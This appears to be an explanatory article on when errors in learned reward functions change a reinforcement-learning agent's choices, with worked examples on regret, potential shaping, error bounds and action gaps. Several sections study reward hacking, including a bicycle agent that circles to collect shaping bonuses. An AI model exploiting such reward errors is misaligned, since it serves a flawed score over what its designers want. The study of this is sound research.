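# When errors in a learned reward function change behaviour and when they do not

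## What does it mean for an error in a learned reward to matter?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a decision problem. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as it can. For many tasks nobody can write a suitable reward function by hand, so developers fit one to demonstrations of people doing the task or to people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. The result is called a learned reward. It is also widely called a "proxy reward", and in language-model training the usual name is "reward model". The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designer or user would want. Developers learn a substitute because the true reward is normally unavailable.

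A learned reward function almost never matches the true one on every outcome, and any difference between them is a reward error. Some reward errors make the agent behave much worse, while others, including some very large ones, do not change its behaviour at all.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-planning reward fitted to about 110 million recorded trips to capture how travellers trade off time against hills, safety, scenery and road condition. Each move from one road segment to the next has a reward of zero or less, and the software recommends the route with the highest total. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked the best route as private property because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The route's reward was therefore much too low, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. One of the fitted models, which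 had a separate parameter for every link in the road network, learned to correct for the error. The same error on a lane that no sensible route uses would not have changed the route any driver was given.

### States, policies and regret

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount rate γ. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′) in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. On the road map, the states are segments and the actions are turns. A language model answering a prompt can be modelled as a one-step Markov decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

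A policy, written π, gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. Following a policy produces a course of events, and the return of that course is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of what it would count for now. Route planning doesn't need discounting (γ = 1) because every trip ends. The expected return J(π) is the average of G over everything that might happen under π, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J.

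Write R for the true reward, R̂ for the learned one, and π̂ for the policy that comes out when R̂ is the target. Regret is the true return lost by using π̂ instead of the best available policy π*:

regret = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂)

Both terms use the true reward, and the learned reward affects the result only through the policy it leads to. Because the raw figure depends on the units of R, Skalse and colleagues compare it with the range between the best and worst achievable returns, so a loss of 2 counts as large when the range is only 3. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapt the definition for language models by comparing the policy with the best one within a fixed distance of the model's starting point. They also distinguish the error of the reward model from the regret of the policy trained on it, which people often conflate when discussing reward models.

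### Visitation

The link between the two runs through how often the agent does things. The visitation of a transition under a policy (technically, the policy's occupancy measure) is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with later occasions discounted:

η^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the transition at time t is s, a, s′)

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of visitation defined over state-action pairs and describe it as a "discounted frequency". Suppose a policy crosses a bridge on half its trips, always as its third move, at time t = 2. With γ = 0.9, the visitation of that crossing is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. If the crossing has a reward of −4, it contributes 0.405 × −4 = −1.62 to the expected return.

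Adding up such contributions over all transitions gives the whole expected return. To see why, write J(π) as a sum over time steps, where each step contributes γᵗ times the probability of each transition times its reward. The reward of a transition does not depend on when it happens, so one can collect all the terms that belong to the same transition, and what multiplies R(s, a, s′) is then exactly its visitation. Hence

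J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′), or in short J(π) = η^π · R.

The identity splits expected return into a part that depends on the policy and the environment and a part that depends on the reward alone. If ε = R̂ − R is the reward error, the learned reward misjudges a policy's return by η^π · ε. That misjudgement need not do any harm, since the agent has to choose between policies and an equal misjudgement of all of them cancels. Take a policy π₁ that is truly better than π₂. The learned reward puts them in the wrong order exactly when

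(η^π₂ − η^π₁) · ε > (η^π₁ − η^π₂) · R.

The left side is the net advantage that the error gives π₂, and the right side is the true advantage of π₁. If both policies make a transition equally often, that transition contributes nothing to the left side, however wrong its learned reward is.

Suppose the direct route through the gate has a true cost of 10 and the detour a true cost of 15. An undeserved charge of 4 on the gate raises the direct route to 14, which is still lower than 15, so the software still chooses it and regret is zero. A charge of 26 raises it to 36, so the software sends the driver on the detour and regret is 5. A charge of 260 also produces a regret of 5. Regret jumps from 0 to 5 once the charge is large enough to change the choice of route, and increasing the charge further does not change it.

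As Karwowski and colleagues explain, the possible visitations in a finite problem form a solid with flat faces, and the best policy corresponds to the point of that solid furthest in the direction of the reward. There is always a best point at a corner. Changing the reward's direction a little usually leaves the same corner best. Changing it far enough makes another corner best, and the policy jumps.

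A decision-relevant error is a reward error that changes the resulting policy and thereby changes the true return. A switch between two equally good policies does not count.

### Four outcomes and five learned rewards

In the smallest example, an agent makes one choice among four outcomes, A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 10, 8, 2 and 0. It always picks the outcome with the highest learned reward. Each choice leads to a single transition, so its expected return is the reward of that outcome. The table gives five learned reward functions, made up for illustration. The Euclidean error is the square root of the sum of the four squared differences between the learned and true rewards.

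| | Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Euclidean error | Outcome taken | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25, 21, 9, 5 | 21.6 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 0, 2 | 2.83 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 2, 0 | 2.83 | B | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 2, 11 | 11 | D | 10 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 2, −11 | 11 | A | 0 |

Learned reward 1 has the largest error in the table but causes no loss of true reward, because doubling the true reward and adding 5 preserves the ordering of every policy here. Learned rewards 4 and 5 are each wrong only about D, the worst outcome, and both are off by 11. The one that overrates D ranks it above A, whose true lead over D is only 10, so the agent chooses D and loses as much true reward as it could. Underrating D by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choice, because it would not have chosen D anyway. Learned rewards 2 and 3 each swap two neighbouring outcomes in the ranking, but only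 the swap of A and B changes which outcome ranks first.

Row 1 also shows why errors should not be judged one at a time. The error on B is +13. If that were the only error, B would score 21 against 10 for A, and the agent would choose B, with a regret of 2. But the error of +15 on A raises its score to 25, so the agent still chooses A. Whether an error changes the decision depends on the other errors, and a reviewer who looked only at B would wrongly conclude that its error does.

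A similar gap appears in an experiment on world models, which are learned models that predict the next state. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, placed an agent in a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Other features, such as a colour and two drifting objects, were irrelevant to the task. The researchers added noise to the predictions and moved it between relevant and irrelevant features. Two models whose total error differed by 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of attempts. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant features alone. Part of this result holds by construction, because the planner had access only to the predictions' relevant features, which the researchers knew from having built the grid. When they had to estimate relevance from a learned model instead,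 they reported a negative result. The experiment also concerns predicted states, not rewards, so it supports the table's arithmetic only by analogy.

### What decides whether an error matters

Whether an error in a learned reward affects the agent's decisions depends on the environment, the policies available to the agent, and the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, so it cannot be determined from the reward alone.

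*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of the environment's role, in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same expected return, so regret is zero for any learned reward, even the true reward with its sign reversed. In most environments, more errors matter, and a change in the environment can make a harmless error harmful. If A and B became unreachable in the four-outcome example, learned reward 2 would send the agent to D instead of C.

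An error can also start to matter when more policies become available. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a learned reward hackable if the agent can switch from one available policy to another that has a higher learned return but a lower true return. On the four fixed choices, learned reward 5 is not hackable, because it ranks them as the true reward does. If the agent can randomise, it can take A with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.7. This mixture has a true return of 3, which is higher than C's 2, but a learned return of −4.7, which is lower than C's. Learned reward 5 is then hackable, because switching from the mixture to C raises the learned return and lowers the true one.

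This is an instance of a general theorem in the same paper. If the available policies include some policy and all small variations of it, a learned reward is unhackable only if it ranks the available policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and corrects a companion result for finite sets of policies. In the corrected version, as long as the policies' visitations do not all lie on one line, some non-trivial reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward and is still unhackable. Such a reward can differ from the true one only over ties, because reversing the order of any two policies would make it hackable.

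Unhackability is a much stricter condition than low regret because it applies to every pair of policies, including pairs the agent would never choose between. An agent that maximizes learned reward still picks A under learned reward 5, whether or not mixtures are allowed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that one might not care about hacks among policies with low learned reward, since a good enough learning algorithm should not end up with them.

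Whether an error matters also depends on the procedure used to optimise the reward. The table assumes an agent that compares all the options and takes the top one, whereas language-model training starts from an initial policy and shifts probability step by step towards responses that score well. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified model of such training, that a wrong reward on a sufficiently improbable response has a negligible effect over a limited run. An agent that almost never produces D could therefore train for a while on learned reward 4 without harm, while an agent that compares all the options loses 10 immediately. They also find that some errors make the true reward rise faster, which cannot happen for an agent that already finds the exact optimum.

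Conversely, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even when a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, a language model trained with it can improve extremely slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. Those responses differ from one language model to another, so the same reward model can work well for one and badly for another.

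### Why a plain count of errors misleads

It matters which errors change behaviour because developers cannot correct them all. Wen and colleagues note that developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on human-annotated preference data, which is limited. Developers can also train a policy on the learned reward and observe what it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is often expensive, and that it can lead developers to reject a good reward because training failed, or to accept a bad one because it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment.

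So developers use a score instead, but a score that counts every error alike can reject a usable reward and accept a harmful one. Ranking the five learned rewards by Euclidean error and discarding the worst would remove number 1, which is usable, and keep number 3, which leads to a loss of 2. Ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, does better. Numbers 1 and 5 get all six pairs right, and number 4 gets only three. But numbers 2 and 3 each get five right, so they receive the same score even though only number 3's error causes a loss.

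Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy only loosely predicts performance in real language models. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.75 for picking the best of several sampled responses and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. Because a reward model stood in for human preferences, the exact figures may not carry over to people.

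Whether an error matters affects which outcomes are worth comparing next. If an agent can reach all four outcomes and takes the highest-scoring one, more comparisons between C and D would correct learned reward 2 without changing what the agent does. The same effort spent comparing A and B would eliminate all the regret from learned reward 3.

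## Which errors leave the agent's choice unchanged?

In the four-outcome example, doubling every reward and adding 5 did not change which outcome the agent took. Problems with several steps allow more kinds of harmless error, some of which look severe on single transitions. The safest errors preserve the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected return. An agent that maximises expected return will then still pick the best policy from any subset available to it. Other errors reorder some of the policies but still rank the best one first, and they are harmless only if the agent can find and use that policy.

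### Errors that preserve the whole ordering

The simplest case is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A policy's expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by visitation, so scaling multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

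γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. Their subject was reward shaping, in which a developer deliberately adds hints to a reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. The result applies just as well to a learned reward that happens to differ from the true one by a term of this form.

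Suppose an agent can get from a start state to an end state by two routes, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One route passes through a middle state and has true rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The other goes straight to the end for a reward of 0.5. Suppose also that the potential Φ is 10 at the middle state and 0 at the other two.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Learned reward |
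| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start → middle | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 9 |
| middle → end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| start → end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

This learned reward is very inaccurate when judged move by move, and it even has the wrong sign on the move that completes the better route. But that route still returns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, and the direct route still returns 0.5.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

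[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant. The difference in visitation multiplied by the error, the quantity used in the last section to determine whether the learned reward puts two policies in the wrong order, is therefore zero for any two policies.

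The cancellation can fail where an episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the potential of every terminal state to be zero. If Φ(end) were 10 and the other potentials zero, the longer route would gain 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the direct route 0.9 × 10 = 9. The returns would become 9.0 for the longer route and 9.5 for the direct route, so the agent would take the direct route, which is worse.

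A constant error has the same weakness. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping. With γ below 1, setting Φ(s) = −c/(1−γ) in every state makes the shaping term equal to c. But this works only if the constant is added at every step forever. If episodes can end at different times and nothing is added afterwards, a constant error favours longer episodes when it is positive and shorter ones when it is negative. Subtracting 0.5 from all three true rewards in the route example turns the returns into −0.05 and 0, so the agent goes straight to the end, even though the earlier errors of 9 and 10 did not change its choice.

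Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include the case of a bicycle-riding agent that went round in circles. If an agent gets 1 for each move towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away, it gains reward on every lap and has no reason to arrive. Under potential shaping, it would lose the reward it had gained by approaching the goal when it moved away again.

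The remaining kind of harmless error changes the rewards for chance outcomes but not their average. Suppose the true reward for crossing a bridge is −4 whatever the colour of the traffic light at the far end, and the light is green 75% of the time. A learned reward of 0 for a green light and −16 for a red one is wrong about every crossing. The average is still 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−16) = −4, and the agent can choose whether to cross but not the colour of the light, so its choice is unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It covers any change to the rewards for possible next states that keeps their average the same for each state and action, and any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen. Both conditions depend on the transition probabilities, so an error that is harmless in one environment can affect the agent's choice if the environment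 changes.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards order policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. Their result assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. Ng and colleagues had already shown that when the transition probabilities are unknown, scaling and shaping are the only changes guaranteed to leave the agent's choice unchanged. When those probabilities are fixed, S′-redistribution also leaves it unchanged.

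Counting dimensions shows why no other errors belong on the list. After averaging over next states, a reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Visitations can vary in fewer independent directions because the discounted departures from each state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted arrivals. This gives one constraint per state, which leaves |S| × (|A| − 1) directions. An error in any of the other |S| directions changes every policy's return by the same amount, and shaping can produce any such error because it has one free number per state. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each, there are 400 rewards and 100 such directions, plus one more for scale. An arbitrary error will almost always have some component outside these directions, so most errors change the ordering of some policies.

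A learned reward can rank every possible course of events correctly and still change the agent's choice. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 10, 8 and 0, and the learned reward keeps their order but gives them 10, 2 and 0. An agent that can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a fair coin between the other two will now toss the coin, because its expected reward of 5 is more than 2. The middle outcome is truly worth 8, so the agent loses 8 − 5 = 3 in expectation. This matters for rewards fitted to people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the ranking, which is not enough in environments with chance. Noisy comparisons can reveal more if people make more mistakes when two attempts are close in value, because the rate of mistakes then indicates how far apart the values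 are. They caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

Preserving the ordering guarantees the same choice only for an agent that always takes the highest-value action. Some agents choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, and for them the scale of the reward matters. If one of two actions has a value 2 higher than the other, such an agent might take it 88% of the time, and doubling all the rewards would raise this to 98%. Shaping doesn't change those probabilities, but it can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on some learners as changing their initial value estimates.

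### Errors that reorder policies but keep the best one

Learned reward 2 in the earlier table swapped the two worst outcomes, which no combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution could do. The swap did no harm because the agent took the best outcome anyway. An agent that finds the optimum needs only the top of the ordering to be right, so the learned reward can differ from the true reward in many more ways than those transformations allow.

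Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe exactly which learned rewards have the same optimal policies as the true reward. A learned reward does if and only if each state s can be given a new value ψ(s) that meets two conditions. For every action that is optimal in s under the true reward, the learned reward plus the discounted new value of the next state must average exactly ψ(s). For every other action, it must average less than ψ(s), by any amount. The freedom in that amount separates these errors from the ordering-preserving ones, since it lets a bad action look slightly bad or catastrophic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this freedom nearly always exists. The only exception is a problem with a single state and two actions, where agreement about the best policies forces agreement about the whole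 ordering, because every policy is a mixture of the two actions and knowing which action is better settles how all the mixtures rank.

In the route example, the longer route stays optimal as long as

r(start → middle) + 0.9 × r(middle → end) ≥ r(start → end).

Learned rewards of −100, 200 and 50 satisfy this condition, since −100 + 180 = 80, which is more than 50. They are far from 0, 1 and 0.5, and checking them required no rescaling or shaping of those numbers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the general form of the condition for inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Oh's slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first steps for a reward that depends only on the current state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.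 The value of a state under a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality like the one above. The rewards that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy all of these inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies all these inequalities, because both sides are zero. But it makes every policy optimal, including the worst, so an agent trained on it might learn any of them. For the agent to reliably choose the truly best policy, that policy must have a strictly higher return than every other policy under the learned reward.

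### How much error the best policy can survive

Suppose a developer knows only how large the errors are, and not where they fall or which way they point. On every transition, the learned reward is within ε_max of the true one. The visitations of any policy add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), since the agent makes one transition at each step. The learned reward can therefore misjudge the return of any policy by at most ε_max/(1−γ). Applying this limit to the truly best policy π* and to the policy π̂ that the agent chooses gives

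J_R(π*) ≤ J_R̂(π*) + ε_max/(1−γ)
 ≤ J_R̂(π̂) + ε_max/(1−γ)
 ≤ J_R(π̂) + 2ε_max/(1−γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest learned return. Comparing the two ends shows that regret is at most 2ε_max/(1−γ). The worst case arises when the learned reward undervalues the best policy and overvalues a rival, both by the largest possible amount.

The same limit gives a condition for zero regret. If the true return of π* exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by more than 2ε_max/(1−γ), π* also has the highest return under the learned reward, so the agent still chooses it. (Two policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches count as one.) Checking the deterministic policies is enough, because they are the corners of the solid of possible visitations and no randomised policy can have a higher return than the best of them.

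The limit on the agent's loss is 20 times the error when γ = 0.9 and 200 times the error when γ = 0.99. An agent that looks further ahead needs a more accurate reward because a small error can recur over more steps. The limit is also tight. For example, an agent might have to choose between two endless loops with true rewards of 1 and 0.81 per step. Errors of 0.1 can change these to 0.9 and 0.91, so the agent chooses the worse loop and loses 0.19 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 1.9, close to the limit of 2.

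In most problems, larger errors than in this fork leave the choice unchanged. In the route example, the better route leads by 0.4, so the margin rule guarantees the right choice only for errors below 0.02. Calculating from the routes themselves raises that limit to about 0.138. The worst pattern of errors lowers the rewards for both moves of the longer route and raises the reward for the direct one, which closes the gap by (1 + 0.9 + 1) × ε_max = 2.9ε_max. The margin rule gives a lower limit because it allows for two policies that run forever and never share a transition.

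The rule also doesn't distinguish harmful errors from the harmless ones described above. The shaped reward had an error of 10 on one move, for which the rule allows a regret of up to 200, but the actual regret was zero. A developer can get a tighter bound by first removing the scaling and shaping, a step called canonicalisation, and then applying the rule to the remaining error. Even a small error can still change the agent's choice if the true differences between policies are also small. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that if you multiply any reward by a tiny number, the result and its negative are almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

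### The action gap

Many agents choose one action at a time instead of comparing whole policies. In each state s, they estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action a, which is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and they take the action with the highest estimate. This is called acting greedily. The estimates can be wrong because the reward is wrong or because the agent estimated poorly. Let δ be the largest error in any estimate.

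The action gap of a state is the difference in true value between its best action and the best alternative that is not equally good. If the gap is larger than 2δ, the agent chooses correctly there, because even underestimating the best action by δ and overestimating the alternative by δ cannot reverse their order. If the gap is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but its action is never more than 2δ worse than the best.

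The agent's regret is the discounted sum of these shortfalls over the states it visits. If the agent makes one decision and then behaves optimally, it loses the shortfall of that decision. If it makes a second decision before behaving optimally, it also loses γ times the shortfall of the second, and so on for later decisions. If every shortfall were 2δ, the regret would be 2δ/(1−γ), the standard worst-case figure.

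The agent can lose value only in states where the gap between the values of the best two actions is 2δ or less, and there may be few such states. Suppose each state has two actions, γ = 0.9, the agent's value estimates are off by at most δ = 0.5, and the gaps in the states it visits are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The worst-case regret is 2δ/(1 − γ) = 10. But only a tenth of the visits are to states with a gap below 1, where a wrong choice loses an amount equal to the gap, which averages 0.5. Even if the agent chooses wrongly on every one of those visits, its regret is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, a twentieth of the worst-case figure.

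Halving the value error here cuts the regret to a quarter, because it halves both the number of states in which the agent can go wrong and the average cost of going wrong. More generally, if the share of visits to states with a gap of at most t is no larger than c·t^ζ for some positive numbers c and ζ, then

regret ≤ c · (2δ)^(1+ζ) / (1−γ).

The larger ζ is, the rarer small gaps are and the faster regret falls as the estimates improve. If no state has a gap below 2δ, regret is zero. Small errors can change the agent's choice only between actions that are close in value, so the agent loses little by choosing wrongly.

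The share of states with small gaps has to be measured over the states the agent visits under its learned policy, because small gaps may be rare across the whole environment but common in those states. Using action values also weakens the worst-case guarantee. Reward errors of up to ε_max can add up to value errors of ε_max/(1−γ), and substituting this for δ gives a worst case of 2ε_max/(1−γ)², which is worse than the margin rule by a factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the action-gap argument therefore gives a better guarantee than the margin rule only if fewer than a tenth of the agent's visits are to states with small gaps.

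Even δ is the wrong measure for shaping errors, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). In the route example, the value of moving on from the middle state is off by 10, but the gaps between the values of actions in the same state don't change. Only a difference between the errors on two actions in the same state can mislead a greedy agent.

### Unhackable rewards and restricted sets of policies

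The margin rule and the action gap both assume that the agent reaches the optimum of the learned reward or acts greedily on its value estimates. In practice, training can stop before then, so a developer might want the stronger assurance that the learned and true rewards are an unhackable pair, meaning that an increase in learned return never comes with a decrease in true return.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 but the learned reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot simply cleans or does not clean each room, the true and learned rewards are unhackable. To raise the learned reward, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and the most true reward it can lose in exchange is 1, by not cleaning the kitchen. If the learned reward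 leaves out the bedroom as well, the pair becomes hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic then raises the learned reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

Giving every room the same learned reward can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a learned reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same learned reward is hackable, because the robot would choose to clean the attic and the bedroom, for a true total of 2.5, over the kitchen alone.

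An unhackable reward can still lead to regret. A robot that gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen may leave it dirty and end up with a true return of 2 when 3 was possible. Unhackability ensures only that optimising the reward won't lower the true return, not that it will reach the best policy.

As with learned reward 5, the guarantee fails if the robot is allowed to randomise. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic has a higher learned return than cleaning only the kitchen, but half the true return.

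The general theorem, that some change of policy raises the learned return and lowers the true one whenever the two rewards truly disagree, has a geometric explanation. Each reward can be treated as an arrow in the space of visitations, pointing in the direction that raises its return fastest, once any part that adds the same amount to every policy is ignored. Let u (true) and v (learned) be the arrows scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction v − u changes the learned return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the learned return rises and the true return falls whenever the arrows point in different directions. When randomised policies are allowed, some policies have visitations with room around them in every direction, so a small enough step from one of them leads to another available policy. The pair is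 therefore hackable unless θ is zero (both rewards order the policies the same way) or one of the arrows has no length (that reward gives every policy the same return).

The paper shows that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well on the learned reward. The set of policies within any fixed distance of the highest learned return still contains some policy together with every policy close enough to it, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. But the policy changes used in the argument can be tiny, and so can the harm. The paper suggests that one could ignore any loss of true return below some threshold, and the margin rule supplies one. The reasoning behind that rule applies to any two policies, so a switch that raises the learned return can never lower the true return by more than 2ε_max/(1−γ).

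A finite set of policies does not allow such small steps. If we gradually change the true reward until two policies swap places, they tie just before they swap. At the first tie, no pair of policies has yet been reversed, so the reward at that point is unhackable, even though it no longer orders the policies as the true reward does. The argument requires at least one other pair to remain untied. With only two policies, the first tie makes the reward useless because it ranks both equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original theorem because of exceptions of this sort.

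Even then, a developer cannot always tie the policies they choose, meaning give them equal value. The researchers examined a problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of those policies can be produced by a reward. For one of those 12, a reward can tie the two worst policies and keep the others apart, but any reward that ties the middle two either reverses some other pair or makes all four equal. A developer may therefore be unable to simplify a reward by ignoring one distinction without losing or reversing others.

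The definition also counts policies that would never arise in training, which the paper acknowledges may make it too strict. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its learned reward function would not assign a high reward for doing so. The paper raises more concern about simple behaviour with a high true return and a low learned return. An agent may pick up such behaviour early in training, when everything seems to be going well, and then abandon it as it optimises the learned reward further.

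*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It covers only learned rewards that correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy picks at random among the four outcomes worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, for an average of 5. Learned reward 3 is not hackable, because it leads the agent to B, which is worth 8, although the agent still loses 2 compared with the best choice. Learned reward 4 is hackable, because it leads the agent to D, which is worth 0, despite a weak positive correlation of about 0.23 with the true reward. Learned reward 5 is hackable under the stricter definition once the agent can randomise, but not under this one, because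 the agent takes A.

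## When does an error in a rarely visited state do no harm?

The margin rule in the last section uses the largest error on any transition, so one large error on a road that nobody uses weakens the guarantee for the whole map. Weighting each error by how often its transition is visited avoids this, but the result depends on which policy's visits are counted.

### The signed regret bound

Adding and subtracting the learned returns of π*, the truly best policy, and π̂, the best policy under the learned reward, splits the regret into three brackets:

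regret = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the truly best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the policy that the agent chose. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it and writing each return as visitation times reward gives

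regret ≤ (η^π* − η^π̂) · (R − R̂).

With ε = R̂ − R as before, each transition contributes its error ε multiplied by how much more often π̂ makes it than π* does. An error of any size therefore contributes nothing if neither policy makes the transition or if both make it equally often. Because visitation is discounted, two routes that share a bridge visit it equally only if they cross it at the same point in the trip. With γ = 0.9, a crossing has a visitation of 0.81 as the third move and 0.729 as the fourth, so an error of 20 on the bridge would still contribute 1.62.

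Of the errors that remain, overvaluing the chosen course or undervaluing the truly best one raises the bound, and the opposite errors lower it. Potential shaping does not change the bound, so there is no need to remove it first, as there was with the margin rule.

In the four-outcome example, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 10, 8, 2 and 0. Learned reward 3 undervalues A by 2 and overvalues B by 2, so the agent takes B. The bound is 2 + 2 = 4, and the actual regret is 2. Learned reward 4 gives A its correct value but overvalues D by 11, and the agent takes D. The bound is 11, and the regret is 10. Under learned reward 5, the agent takes A, the best outcome under the true reward. The agent's visitation is then identical to the optimal policy's, so both the bound and the regret are 0.

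The differences of 2 and 1 come from the bracketed term that the derivation dropped, which is the chosen outcome's lead over A in learned reward. This lead can be very large. When the map scored the gated route 260 too low, the detour led by 255 in learned reward, so the bound is 260 although the driver loses only 5. The bound is therefore more useful for finding errors that could matter than for estimating the loss.

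The size of the bound also depends on the units of the learned reward. Halving learned reward 3 gives 4, 5, 1 and 0. This undervalues A by 6 and B by 3, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. The agent still takes B because the learned reward undervalues A by more. The harm comes from overvaluing the chosen course relative to the best one.

### Why overvaluing is usually worse

A developer cannot calculate the signed bound in advance, since π̂ is unknown until training ends and π* depends on the true reward. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a related bound that looks at errors on all the options. It holds for any decision-maker that maximises a stand-in for its true objective. Applied to policies, it is

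regret ≤ min over π of {[J_R(π*) − J_R(π)] + [J_R(π) − J_R̂(π)]} + max over π of [J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)].

The minimum is the smallest sum, over all policies, of how far a policy truly falls short of the best one and how much the learned reward undervalues it. It is small if there is at least one good policy that the learned reward does not undervalue much. The maximum is the largest overvaluation of any policy, so it is small only if the learned reward overvalues no policy much.

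| Learned reward | Regret | Signed bound | Bound of Buckman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

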